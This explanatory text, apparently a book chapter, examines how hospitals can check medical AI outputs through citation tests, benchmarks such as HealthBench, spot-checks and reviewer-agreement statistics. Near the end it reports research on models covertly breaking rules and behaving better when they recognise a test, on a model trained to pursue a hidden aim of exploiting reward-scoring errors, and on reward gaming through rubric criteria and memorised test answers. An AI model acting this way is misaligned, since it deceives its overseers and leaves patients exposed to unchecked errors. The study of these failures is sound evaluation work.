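The missing control probably doesn't explain the gap, since Khan and Bhuyan's control rate was zero for that kind of passage. Scoring explains some of it. Wallat and colleagues counted only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer. If they had counted the other cases as failures to follow the planted words, 57% would have become 40% or less. The model, the prompt or the choice of planted words could explain the rest.

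The probe measures how often a few matching words can change which passage a model cites, so neither result means that the same share of a model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. A model that used the article about Ledger the first time might still cite the planted words the second time, and a model that never cites them might have answered from memory. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages may be following instructions when it cites the cartoon passage, because that passage now contains the words "Heath Ledger plays the". They haven't checked by hand how often this explanation fits.

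A hospital could test more directly whether the assistant uses a source by changing a fact in it. For example, it could edit a retrieved paper so that drug B, not drug A, depends on the kidneys. If the assistant still names drug A and cites the edited paper, the statement didn't come from that paper. The hospital would have to edit every passage that contains the fact, because the assistant could otherwise take it from another one.

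Training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to fix its citations. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same 7-billion-weight model by rewarding correct answers. None followed the plants clearly less often than the original model, and one followed them slightly more often on one set of questions. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points. This makes sense, because the training rewarded a right answer equally whether or not its citation was faithful.

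### Whether an unused source is good enough

If a paper supports the claim, it may not matter that the model didn't use it to reach the claim. Once the doctor has read a good study showing that the kidneys clear drug A, she has the same evidence whether the assistant started from that study or found it afterwards. People often find their references afterwards too. A specialist who has known a fact for twenty years may look up a reference only when she writes the fact down, and nobody thinks the reference worthless for that reason. In Babic and colleagues' terms, the paper is a normative reason for the claim even if it was never the motivating one.

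Wallat and colleagues think this isn't enough in fields such as law and medicine, where documents are complex and a reader can easily misjudge whether one supports a claim. They also want evidence that the model used the document it cites. In their view, citing a document the model didn't use can lead readers to trust the system more than they should. But a model can use a document and still misinterpret it, so someone would still have to check whether the document supports the claim.

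There is a better argument against unused sources, which concerns selection. If a model settles on an answer and then looks for a paper that agrees, it may find one even when the answer is wrong. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the assistant is right about 80% of questions of a certain kind. When it answers first and searches afterwards, it finds a supporting paper for 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Given that a supporting paper turned up, the chance that the answer is right is

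$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.95}{0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.60} \approx 86\%$$

Now suppose that it weighs all the retrieved papers before answering, and so ends up with a supporting citation for 90% of its right answers but only 15% of its wrong ones:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.90}{0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.15} = 96\%$$

The doctor might see the same paper in both cases, and it would support the claim equally well. But in the first case she learns little from it, because the assistant would probably have found some paper anyway.

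How much this should worry her depends on the claim. One sound study can settle how the body clears a drug, so it hardly matters how the assistant came to cite it. But a dozen trials may disagree about whether drug B causes fewer bleeds than drug A. She could search for the opposing trials herself, or read a review that covers all of them. She would then rely on the literature rather than on the assistant's choice of papers, so whether the assistant used its source would matter much less for that patient.

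Use also matters to the hospital when its documents change. Suppose it replaces an old dosing guideline in the assistant's document collection with a corrected one. An assistant that takes its doses from the guideline will change its answers, but one that gives doses from memory and attaches whichever document looks closest may keep recommending the old dose and cite the new guideline for it. Before the replacement, this assistant would have passed checks of citation support because the dose it remembered matched the old guideline, so the hospital could have found the problem in advance only by testing for use.

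### Outputs with no source to cite

Some outputs have no source that could support them. Suppose a neural network reads a patient's record and estimates that she has a 23% risk of a stroke within five years. No paper contains that estimate, because the network computed it from her data and its weights. As with a diagnosis from a scan, a paper could only report how accurate the network is overall.

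With a readable scoring sheet, by contrast, every part of a patient's total can have a source, even though the total itself appears in no publication. If the sheet adds two points for a previous stroke, its makers can cite the study that showed why it deserves two points.

Many answers from a language model combine claims that a source can support with the model's own judgement. For example, the model can cite a paper for the claim that the kidneys clear drug A, and yesterday's blood test in the patient's record for the claim that her kidneys are failing. But to conclude that she should take drug B, the model has to weigh those facts against her age, her other drugs and her risk of bleeding, and no document contains that judgement about her. If the model cites a paper for the conclusion anyway, the paper can support a premise at most.

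A specialist could still assess the recommendation by checking whether the conclusion follows from the premises. She can't do that for the network's 23% score, because it has no stated premises. She would have to rely on the network's record, such as how often similar patients with scores near 23% later had a stroke.

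## Expert-built benchmark datasets and the faults they miss

When nobody can follow how a system reached an output, its record on other cases may be the best evidence available. That record usually comes from a benchmark dataset, a fixed set of test cases with reference answers or scoring criteria. The simplest work like exams, such as MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that a model from the company OpenEvidence scored 100% on MedQA. Once one system has a perfect score, the test can't show whether a later one is better. And if any reference answer is wrong, the model with the perfect score must have given that wrong answer too.

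### How physicians built HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test models on conversations instead of exam questions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the company worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The set contains 5,000 conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a clinician. Software generated some of them, and others came from people trying to make models fail. OpenAI then selected conversations for difficulty, so the set isn't a random sample of what people ask.

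Physicians wrote 48,562 scoring criteria, or about ten for each conversation. A criterion describes something that a good answer should do, or a mistake that a bad one might make, and it adds or subtracts points. For the hospital doctor's question about blood thinners, the criteria might look like this invented set:

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a drug that is suitable for failing kidneys | +10 | Yes |
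| Explains that the other drug could build up | +5 | Yes |
| Advises another kidney test within three months | +5 | No |
| Tells the doctor to stop all blood thinners at once | −10 | No |

The score is the number of points earned divided by the highest possible number:

$$\frac{10 + 5}{10 + 5 + 5} = 75\%$$

Someone chose to weight the right drug twice as heavily as the reason for it. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, criticizes HealthBench for lacking a transparent rationale for such weights and a formal link between its criteria and the strength of the medical evidence. GAPS generates its own criteria automatically from medical guidelines. This makes a criterion easier to defend, but guidelines often include little about patients with several illnesses, and doctors are most likely to want advice about those patients.

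Physicians can't read every answer from every new model, so a language model, GPT-4.1, grades each answer against each criterion. The news site The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. This is a modest standard. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) puts both kinds of agreement at 55% to 75%. It also reports that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases in which two or more had judged the same answer by the same criterion.

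Replacing harsh or lenient physicians wouldn't help much, because differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Writing fuller cases might therefore settle some disagreements, but not most, since missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation. When physicians still disagree, test builders can take a majority vote, ask another expert or drop the criterion. If they take a majority vote, people who see only the final score won't know that the experts disagreed.

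Test makers also have to decide what to hold back. OpenAI published HealthBench, so others can inspect the criteria and repeat the tests, but developers can also train on it. A private set is harder to train on, but also harder to criticise. Test makers can also hold back material for checking the grader. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 yes-or-no criteria per case, tuned a grader on answers from 12 models and checked it on answers from 11 others. It used a separate grader for most scoring, introduced only after the experts had finished writing the criteria.

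### What a score supports

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, medical paperwork and research questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, while answers written by doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI built the test and ran it on its own product. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for newer models, none of which wrote out long reasoning before answering. HealthBench Hard is a difficult subset of the original benchmark.

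| Model | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.2 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.0 | 57.8 |
| KMed-31B, a medical model | 25.3 | 43.1 |

These scores include a correction for length. A long answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so the correction takes off about 7.8 points for every extra 1,000 characters on HealthBench Hard. The report's figures imply that it counts from 2,000 characters. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100, so its score before the correction must have been roughly

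$$25.3 + 7.84 \times \frac{4100 - 2000}{1000} \approx 42$$

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.6 before the correction, so the correction reversed the order of the two models. Which model is better on this test therefore depends on how much a reader minds long answers. Published values can also contain simple mistakes. In September 2026 OpenAI revised the HealthBench values it had published for its newest model, GPT-6 Astra.

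One system could score 59 by earning 59% of the points on every answer, and another by getting 59% of the answers perfect and the rest completely wrong. The second would be much more dangerous in a hospital, which would need the scores for individual cases to tell the two apart.

What a benchmark score supports is a claim about the average over cases like those in the test. With 5,000 cases, that average can be very precise. If the scores of single answers typically differ from the average by 30 points (an invented figure), the uncertainty from sampling is only about

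$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{5000}} \approx 0.4 \text{ points}$$

But the answer about the doctor's next patient may be 30 points better or worse than the average, however many cases the test contains. She can use the score to decide how much to expect from the assistant before she reads the answer, and she has to judge the answer itself in some other way. Even the average is reliable only if the criteria measure what matters, the reference answers are right, the model hasn't seen them, and the hospital's patients resemble the test cases.

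### Errors that no criterion covers

The invented answer about blood thinners would still earn 75% if it gave a dose 100 times too high, because none of the four criteria mentions the dose. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often scoring criteria miss such errors. They took a model's answers to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model plant a single error of a known type in each, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or an invented study. Then they scored both versions with the benchmark's own criteria. They repeated the test on HealthBench Professional and a third benchmark.

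Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, looked at 117 of the pairs. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or the treatment. Yet on all three benchmarks, the most common result was that both versions got the same score.

Farrow and colleagues summarise the results with a number that counts each pair as 1 if the original scored higher, ½ if the scores tied and 0 if the version with the error scored higher. Blind guessing would give 0.5. If $w$, $t$ and $l$ are the shares of wins, ties and losses for the original, then

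$$w + \tfrac{1}{2}t = 0.599 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w - l = 2 \times 0.599 - 1 \approx 0.2$$

On HealthBench, the original scored higher than the damaged version only 20 percentage points more often than it scored lower. HealthBench Professional did little better than chance, probably in part because it had about two criteria per question, compared with about eleven for HealthBench. Wrong doses were among the errors the criteria caught least often, although the reviewers agreed strongly that such errors matter. The criteria more often caught mistakes their writers could foresee, such as telling a patient with chest pain to wait.

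The planted errors may differ from those that models make on their own, and nobody had checked that the original answers were free of mistakes. These limitations affect how often a damaged answer should lose, but they can't explain why a dangerous dose so often left a score unchanged. A high HealthBench score is evidence that a model does what physicians thought to ask for, but much weaker evidence that it makes no other errors.

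More specific criteria help. In a separate experiment with answers that contained subtle errors, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked particular facts, and the share of tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. But nobody can list every fact that an answer might get wrong. They also tried software that splits an answer into claims and searches for evidence on each. In 380 pairs where the scores had tied, it isolated the planted error as a claim 88.7% of the time and flagged 87.5% of those, which means that it caught about

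$$0.887 \times 0.875 \approx 78\%$$

It also flagged something in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been right, but a doctor who saw warnings on more than half of all sound answers would soon stop reading the warnings.

Reading the model's computation would do little to help the doctor here, because a pharmacist can spot a wrong dose in the answer without knowing where it came from. A trial of the model in use would also reveal a pattern of wrong doses, but a hospital would prefer to check the model's doses beforehand.

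### Wrong reference answers

A benchmark can also mark good answers as bad. The clearest evidence comes from software, where scoring ought to be easier because a computer can run the code. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems. For each, a model reads a bug report and changes the code, and the change passes if it satisfies tests the model can't see. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and throwing out the faulty ones.

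OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of the benchmark. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and the review found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the bug report, so a correct repair failed unless the model happened to choose the same name. In another, the original programmer had fixed three bugs together, and the tests checked all three although the bug report described only one.

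Because OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. It does give a minimum:

$$\frac{0.594 \times 138}{500} \approx 16\%$$

A model that solved all the problems except the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the best published score had recently reached 80.9%. The apparently slow progress towards 100% may mostly have been models approaching the limit of a faulty test. The audit would also have missed the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong code, because such tests make problems look easy and OpenAI looked only at problems that seemed hard.

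Faults are not rare in benchmarks that experts helped produce. At least 16% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were faulty, even though three engineers had reviewed each one. When the research institute Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions, in 2026, it had to address errors in 42% of the problems. A description of what experts checked is therefore more useful than a statement that they validated a dataset.

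Medical reference answers are probably harder to get right than code tests, because nobody can run them. *LiveMedBench* (2026) has 2,756 clinical cases and 16,702 criteria, and two physicians checked a random sample of 50 cases. This is a reasonable way to estimate how many criteria are bad, but these physicians did not check the other 98% of the cases.

Interpreting the network wouldn't have exposed any of these faults, because they were in the test. The engineers found them by reading the problems that a good model kept failing. Similarly, if a hospital's assistant repeatedly fails a question in the same way, a specialist should check the reference answer as well as the assistant's.

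### Test cases in the training data

The same audit found that models had seen some of the problems before. SWE-bench problems come from public code, which AI developers also use to train models. OpenAI noticed the overlap when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's engineers had judged almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that wasn't in the problem description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced a setting with that name.

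OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash gave the original repair for one problem when given only its identification number. GPT-5 had the solutions during the questioning and could have given them away, so OpenAI used another model to check for this in the worst cases. The results show that benchmark material had leaked into the models' training, but not how many points this added to their scores.

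A small leak can matter when models are close together. If a model would get 70% of new questions right, but has memorised a fifth of the test, it will score

$$0.2 \times 100 + 0.8 \times 70 = 76\%$$

Reading the model's reasoning revealed this fault, but only by luck, because GPT-5.2 could have used the same memory without writing it down. Testing with new questions is more dependable. If a model does much worse on equally hard questions that experts wrote after its training ended, its old score was probably inflated. Test makers can also add a distinctive string of text to every file so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data, but this works only if developers look for the string.

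New tests can quickly stop being useful. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for an earlier test, and the best score on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro as well.

HealthBench has a related problem. Farrow and colleagues point out that developers now use scores on written criteria as a reward during training. A model can learn to meet such criteria without seeing the test questions. If the criteria don't cover doses, neither the training nor the test penalises a wrong dose. Farrow and colleagues cite research in which training on such rewards made answers more complete but less factually accurate. A trial with real patients would expose both kinds of inflated score, because a model can't have memorised cases that haven't happened yet.

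### Patients unlike the test cases

Even an error-free benchmark measures performance only on its own mix of cases. It can be a poor guide when the cases in actual use are different, as it was for the eye-disease system that failed on blurred photographs.

HealthBench Professional shows how much the mix can matter. According to The Decoder, about a third of its examples come from doctors who were deliberately looking for weaknesses, and OpenAI included the hardest conversations 3.5 times as often as they would otherwise appear. Suppose that an assistant scores 40 on hard questions and 70 on the rest, and that hard questions make up 10% of ordinary use but 35% of the test. Its averages are

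$$\text{test: } 0.35 \times 40 + 0.65 \times 70 = 59.5$$

$$\text{ordinary use: } 0.10 \times 40 + 0.90 \times 70 = 67$$

On a specialist ward where 80% of the questions are hard, the same assistant would average 46. A hospital that knows its own mix of hard and easy questions can correct for this if the benchmark reports the two separately, but not for kinds of cases the benchmark leaves out. Nigam Shah of Stanford, quoted in Fierce Healthcare, points out that HealthBench concentrates on situations outside health systems. A good score on it may be weak evidence that an assistant can read 200 pages of a hospital patient's notes.

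An interpretable model can help staff anticipate some shifts. If staff can see that a risk score depends on a blood test, and the laboratory changes its equipment, they know to check the score again. With an opaque system, the hospital has to rerun a test on its own recent cases, which detects only shifts that have already happened. This is one reason Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel want validation to continue after release. They leave open how well anyone can validate systems that keep changing.

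Developers do monitor their systems in use. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's claim that the share of health answers flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. No outsider has verified the figure, and it doesn't show how many answers are still flagged, since the share could have fallen from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. Monitoring can also miss faults.

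### The pneumonia and asthma case

Sometimes a model does well on its test because of a pattern that would kill patients if anyone acted on it. Rich Caruana and co-authors described the best-known example, from the 1990s, in a 2015 paper. Researchers trained several kinds of model on the records of earlier patients to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate.

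Another of the models learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew this made no medical sense, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

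The readable rules revealed the asthma pattern, though people often say it was found by looking inside the neural network. The researchers reasoned that the network had probably learned the pattern too, since it had trained on the same records. They could have corrected for asthma, but they worried that the network might have picked up other such patterns that no rule had exposed. They therefore decided against using it on patients and preferred a simpler model.

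Some invented numbers show why an ordinary test would have missed the problem. Suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die without intensive care, and that intensive care prevents 60% of those deaths. In the records, their death rate is

$$0.20 \times (1 - 0.60) = 8\%$$

If 11% of other patients die, and asthma patients die less often because they go to intensive care, a model that rates asthma patients as lower risk is correct. It is also correct on any test cases from the same hospitals, where asthma patients received the same care, so adding more of these cases would only confirm the result. But using the model to decide who can go home causes a distribution shift, because asthma patients then lose the intensive care that kept them alive, and 20% of them die.

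In the 2015 paper, Caruana and co-authors returned to the same problem with a model that adds up a separate contribution for each feature of the patient:

$$\text{risk score} = \beta_0 + f_1(\text{age}) + f_2(\text{asthma}) + f_3(\text{blood pressure}) + \dots$$

They also allowed some pairs of features to interact. Each $f$ is a curve or a number that a doctor can look at, and the asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. A doctor can remove or edit such a term by hand. The model was about as accurate as the opaque ones they compared it with, so in this case they didn't have to choose between accuracy and a readable model.

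London disputes the usual lesson. He argues that the model was biased only if its job was to predict how ill patients would be without treatment. The data could not have supported that job for any patient, because everyone in the records received some treatment and sicker people generally received more. The low figure for asthma was accurate as a prediction of who would die under the care hospitals were already giving. It could even have helped a hospital find other patients who needed more care than they were getting. London adds that with full information about treatments, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous for patients who don't go to intensive care. He concludes that people should first work out which decisions a dataset can support.

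This is a good account of what went wrong, and it shows why editing the asthma term doesn't fully fix the model, since the same problem could affect every other illness that brings extra treatment. But somebody still has to notice that the data don't measure what the hospital needs to know. People noticed here because they could read a rule and knew enough medicine to find it absurd. London's requirement that a model pass a trial of the actual decision would also have caught the error, though possibly only after some patients with asthma had gone home and died.

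Reading a model revealed this fault sooner and more safely than testing would have. But the method depends on a reader who recognises the pattern as wrong, and a misleading pattern about a rare disease might look like a discovery. Nobody had to interpret the neural network to find the fault. A hospital can do the same with an opaque risk score by training a readable model on the same records and having doctors review it. This is hardly possible with a large language model, because the hospital doesn't have the training data and no short list of rules could summarise the model.

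### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model behaves differently because it thinks it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, published a study of models that covertly broke rules. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to stop, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the model was aware of a test and more common if it was not. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models thought they were being tested.

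OpenAI now reports on "metagaming" in new models, its term for written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. It distinguishes this from a narrower case in which the model also acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the result. The measure counts only what a model writes down, so it would miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it.

The Apollo study examined rule-breaking, not medical accuracy, so it doesn't show that a hospital's assistant would give worse advice to real patients. The worry is still reasonable, because benchmark cases tend to be easy to recognise. They are usually tidy and complete and end in a clear question, while real notes contain abbreviations, contradictions and duplicated test results. If a model checks its work more carefully when a question looks like an exam, its score will overstate how well it handles real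 cases.

Making the test resemble ordinary work is better than reading the model's reasoning. The hospital could take old cases with known outcomes, change the patients' names, and add them to the assistant's normal queue of questions. A trial with real patients almost entirely avoids the problem, because the researchers measure the very cases they care about.

### Audits for planted faults

Even a long trial could miss a fault that appears only in unusual circumstances. Some researchers hope to find such faults by examining the network itself. They test their methods by planting a fault and asking other people to find it.

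In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim. The model tried to exploit errors in the software that had scored its answers during training, even where this made the answers worse for users. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the hidden aim, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

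The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, programs that sort a network's activations into many separate patterns that people can try to label. They also searched the training data and tried to elicit the hidden behavior with prompts. Because the teams combined these methods, the result is good evidence for giving auditors full access, but it doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed. A hospital that rents its assistant has limited access, as the fourth team did.

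Evidence from 2026 is similarly mixed. Gurnee and colleagues found signs of malicious training with their lens, but they recommend it only for flagging transcripts. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that such methods won't reliably detect a deceptive model and should be one safeguard among several. One of his reasons is that the tools give an incomplete and partly inaccurate picture of a network, so failing to find a fault doesn't prove there is none.

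How reassuring a clean audit should be depends on how many faults the audit would catch. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and that an audit finds three out of four such faults and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of a fault is

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.25}{0.20 \times 0.25 + 0.80} \approx 6\%$$

That is a large improvement on 20%, but it relies on the figure of three out of four, and nobody knows whether that figure holds for natural faults. Researchers plant faults they can describe, while a fault that arises in training may be spread more thinly through the network or may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

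These audits look for hidden aims, which most of the errors in this section don't involve. A model may get a dose wrong because it learned the wrong number, and a pharmacist checking 200 prescriptions would probably find that error sooner than an auditor with access to the weights.

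## Spot-checks and agreement between reviewers

In a spot-check, experts review a sample of outputs to estimate the error rate of all of them. If a pharmacist checks 200 prescriptions written by a hospital's AI assistant and finds no mistakes, she has evidence about the thousands she hasn't checked. The sample comes from the assistant's everyday work, so it covers the hospital's own patients, and the model can't have memorised their cases. But these outputs have no reference answers, so the estimate is only as reliable as the reviewers' judgement.

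### How many outputs to check

Suppose a share $p$ of the assistant's outputs are wrong, and the pharmacist picks $n$ of them at random. Each has a probability of $1-p$ of being right, so the chance that she finds no errors at all is $(1-p)^n$. If she wants a 95% chance of finding at least one, this can't be more than 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

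For an error rate of 1%, the formula gives 298.1, so she has to check 299 outputs.

If she checks 300 outputs and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below about 1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as $3/n$ after $n$ checks with no errors, which gives 1.5% for her 200 prescriptions. The chance that the true rate is below the limit isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how good the assistant seemed before she started.

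All of this assumes that she recognises every error she reads. If she catches only 70% of them, she finds errors at a rate of $0.7p$, so 300 clean checks show only that

$$0.7p < 1\% \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < 1.4\%$$

The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error:

| True error rate | Reviewer catches every error | Reviewer catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 85 |
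| 1 in 100 | 299 | 427 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,279 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 42,795 |

A detection rate of 70% isn't pessimistic. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 reviewers judged whether patients' cases were adverse events (harm from medical care). The average reviewer recognised an estimated 65% of the real ones, the best 93% and the worst 6%.

On average, the reviewers also flagged 18% of the cases that weren't adverse events. If the pharmacist had the same false-alarm rate when checking 300 outputs with three real errors, she would flag about 53 sound outputs and two of the three errors. Her false-alarm rate would probably be lower on routine prescriptions, since nearly half of the cases in the study were real adverse events and many of the others may have been hard to judge. But someone would still have to recheck her flags before the hospital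 could use them to estimate an error rate.

### Which outputs to check

In a random sample, every output has the same chance of selection. This makes the estimate unbiased, but reviewers spend most of their time on outputs that could do little harm. In a risk-weighted sample, reviewers check dangerous kinds of output more often.

Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers a month, and 500 of them recommend a dose of a high-risk drug. A random sample of 300 would include only about 15 of those. The hospital might instead check 200 high-risk answers and 100 others. If reviewers find 10 errors among the high-risk answers and one among the rest, the raw rate is 11 in 300, or 3.7%. That overstates the error rate for the assistant as a whole, because the sample contains far too many high-risk answers. The hospital has to weight each group by its share of all answers:

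$$0.05 \times \frac{10}{200} + 0.95 \times \frac{1}{100} = 1.2\%$$

The 5% error rate for high-risk drugs is the more useful figure, and a random sample would have estimated it only roughly. Sampling this way leaves more uncertainty about everything else, because 100 answers is a small number.

Rare and severe errors can escape both kinds of sample. If one answer in 10,000 would kill a patient, an assistant that gives 100,000 answers a year makes about ten such errors. A random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including even one. Risk-weighting helps if the hospital knows which answers are risky, but a fatal error may come from a combination nobody listed, such as a common painkiller with an unusual kidney disease. Updates make this worse, because a new version can introduce errors that even thousands of checks on last year's model could not have caught.

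When a drug trial records no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to a spot-check that finds no errors. A reviewer who reads only the recommendation can't tell that it ignores a drug listed on page 40 of the patient's notes. An early check can also miss harm that appears only months later.

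### Kappa and alpha

Inter-reviewer agreement is how often independent reviewers reach the same verdict on an output. If two reviewers often disagree, at least one of them is often wrong, or many of the outputs have no clear right verdict. The simplest measure is the percentage of outputs on which they agree, but this can be high by chance. Two reviewers who each accepted 91% of outputs at random, without reading them, would still agree about 84% of the time.

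Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Here are two invented sets of 100 outputs:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers accept | 85 | 44 |
| Both reject | 3 | 44 |
| Only reviewer 1 rejects | 6 | 6 |
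| Only reviewer 2 rejects | 6 | 6 |
| Observed agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 83.6% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.27 | 0.76 |

In set A, each reviewer accepts 91 outputs and rejects 9, so

$$p_e = 0.91^2 + 0.09^2 = 0.836, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.88 - 0.836}{1 - 0.836} \approx 0.27$$

The two reviewers agree on 88% of outputs, but these are mostly outputs that neither of them rejects. When one reviewer rejects an output, the other also rejects it only one time in three. A hospital that saw only the 88% figure wouldn't know how often the reviewers disagree about which outputs to reject.

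The same two people could have produced both sets, so the higher agreement in set B doesn't show that its reviewers are better. Suppose each reviewer correctly judges about 94% of good outputs and 94% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. On average, they will produce set B if half the outputs are bad and set A if only 3% are. A low kappa therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because it can also occur when bad outputs are rare. It does mean that a single rejection is weak evidence that an output is bad. In set A, only about 31% of the outputs that a given reviewer rejects are really bad, compared with 87% of those that both reject.

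Cohen's kappa requires the same two reviewers to judge every output. Hospital staff work shifts, so a third pharmacist may cover some days and some outputs may get only one verdict. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of reviewers and missing ratings. It compares the disagreement between ratings of the same output, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected if someone had shuffled all the ratings among the outputs, $D_e$:

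$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For set A, alpha also comes to 0.27. On a scale from 1 to 5, alpha can be calculated to give large disagreements more weight, for example by squaring the distance between ratings. A 1 against a 5 then counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5. A negative alpha means reviewers disagree more than they would by chance, perhaps because one tends to rate highly what another rates poorly.

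Many AI evaluations report neither statistic. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no agreement figure corrected for chance. He picked the papers to illustrate various problems, so the proportion may not be typical of the field. He proposes a minimum alpha of 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores used to decide whether to deploy a system. Fixed minimums like these are awkward for spot-checks, because the same two reviewers could meet them on a sample with many errors and miss them on a sample with few.

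### When experts read the same answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models had given to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists worked independently, using a shared rubric that covered eight factors of safety and quality. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers themselves. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the usual minimum of 0.40. For one factor, alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.203.

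The psychiatrists agreed least on answers about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal, and most on answers about attention-deficit disorder. Some consistently gave higher ratings than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and another paid particular attention to culture. If a reply urged someone to call a crisis line immediately, one psychiatrist might consider it responsible while another might think it would end the conversation.

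If the disagreement were random, a larger panel would solve it. With single ratings that correlate at 0.295, the average of ten psychiatrists' ratings would have a reliability of about

$$\frac{10 \times 0.295}{1 + 9 \times 0.295} \approx 0.81$$

Reaching the same reliability for the factor at 0.087 would take about 44 psychiatrists. But Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging can't settle a dispute about what a good answer is. The average of a safety-first rating and an engagement-first rating may represent an approach that neither psychiatrist would use. Certified experts can disagree this way even with a shared rubric, as these three did, but a sample of three is too small to show how common such disputes are in psychiatry.

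A narrower rubric can raise agreement considerably. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 between practising clinicians who rated the same simulated conversations. Its designers had narrowed the questions and arranged them in a fixed sequence, and the clinicians had practised using them. Reviewers have less room to disagree about whether a chatbot gave a crisis number than about whether its reply was safe. But they may end up agreeing only on what is easy to judge, since a reply could give the number in a way that made a desperate person less likely to call it.

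### When reviewers share a mistake

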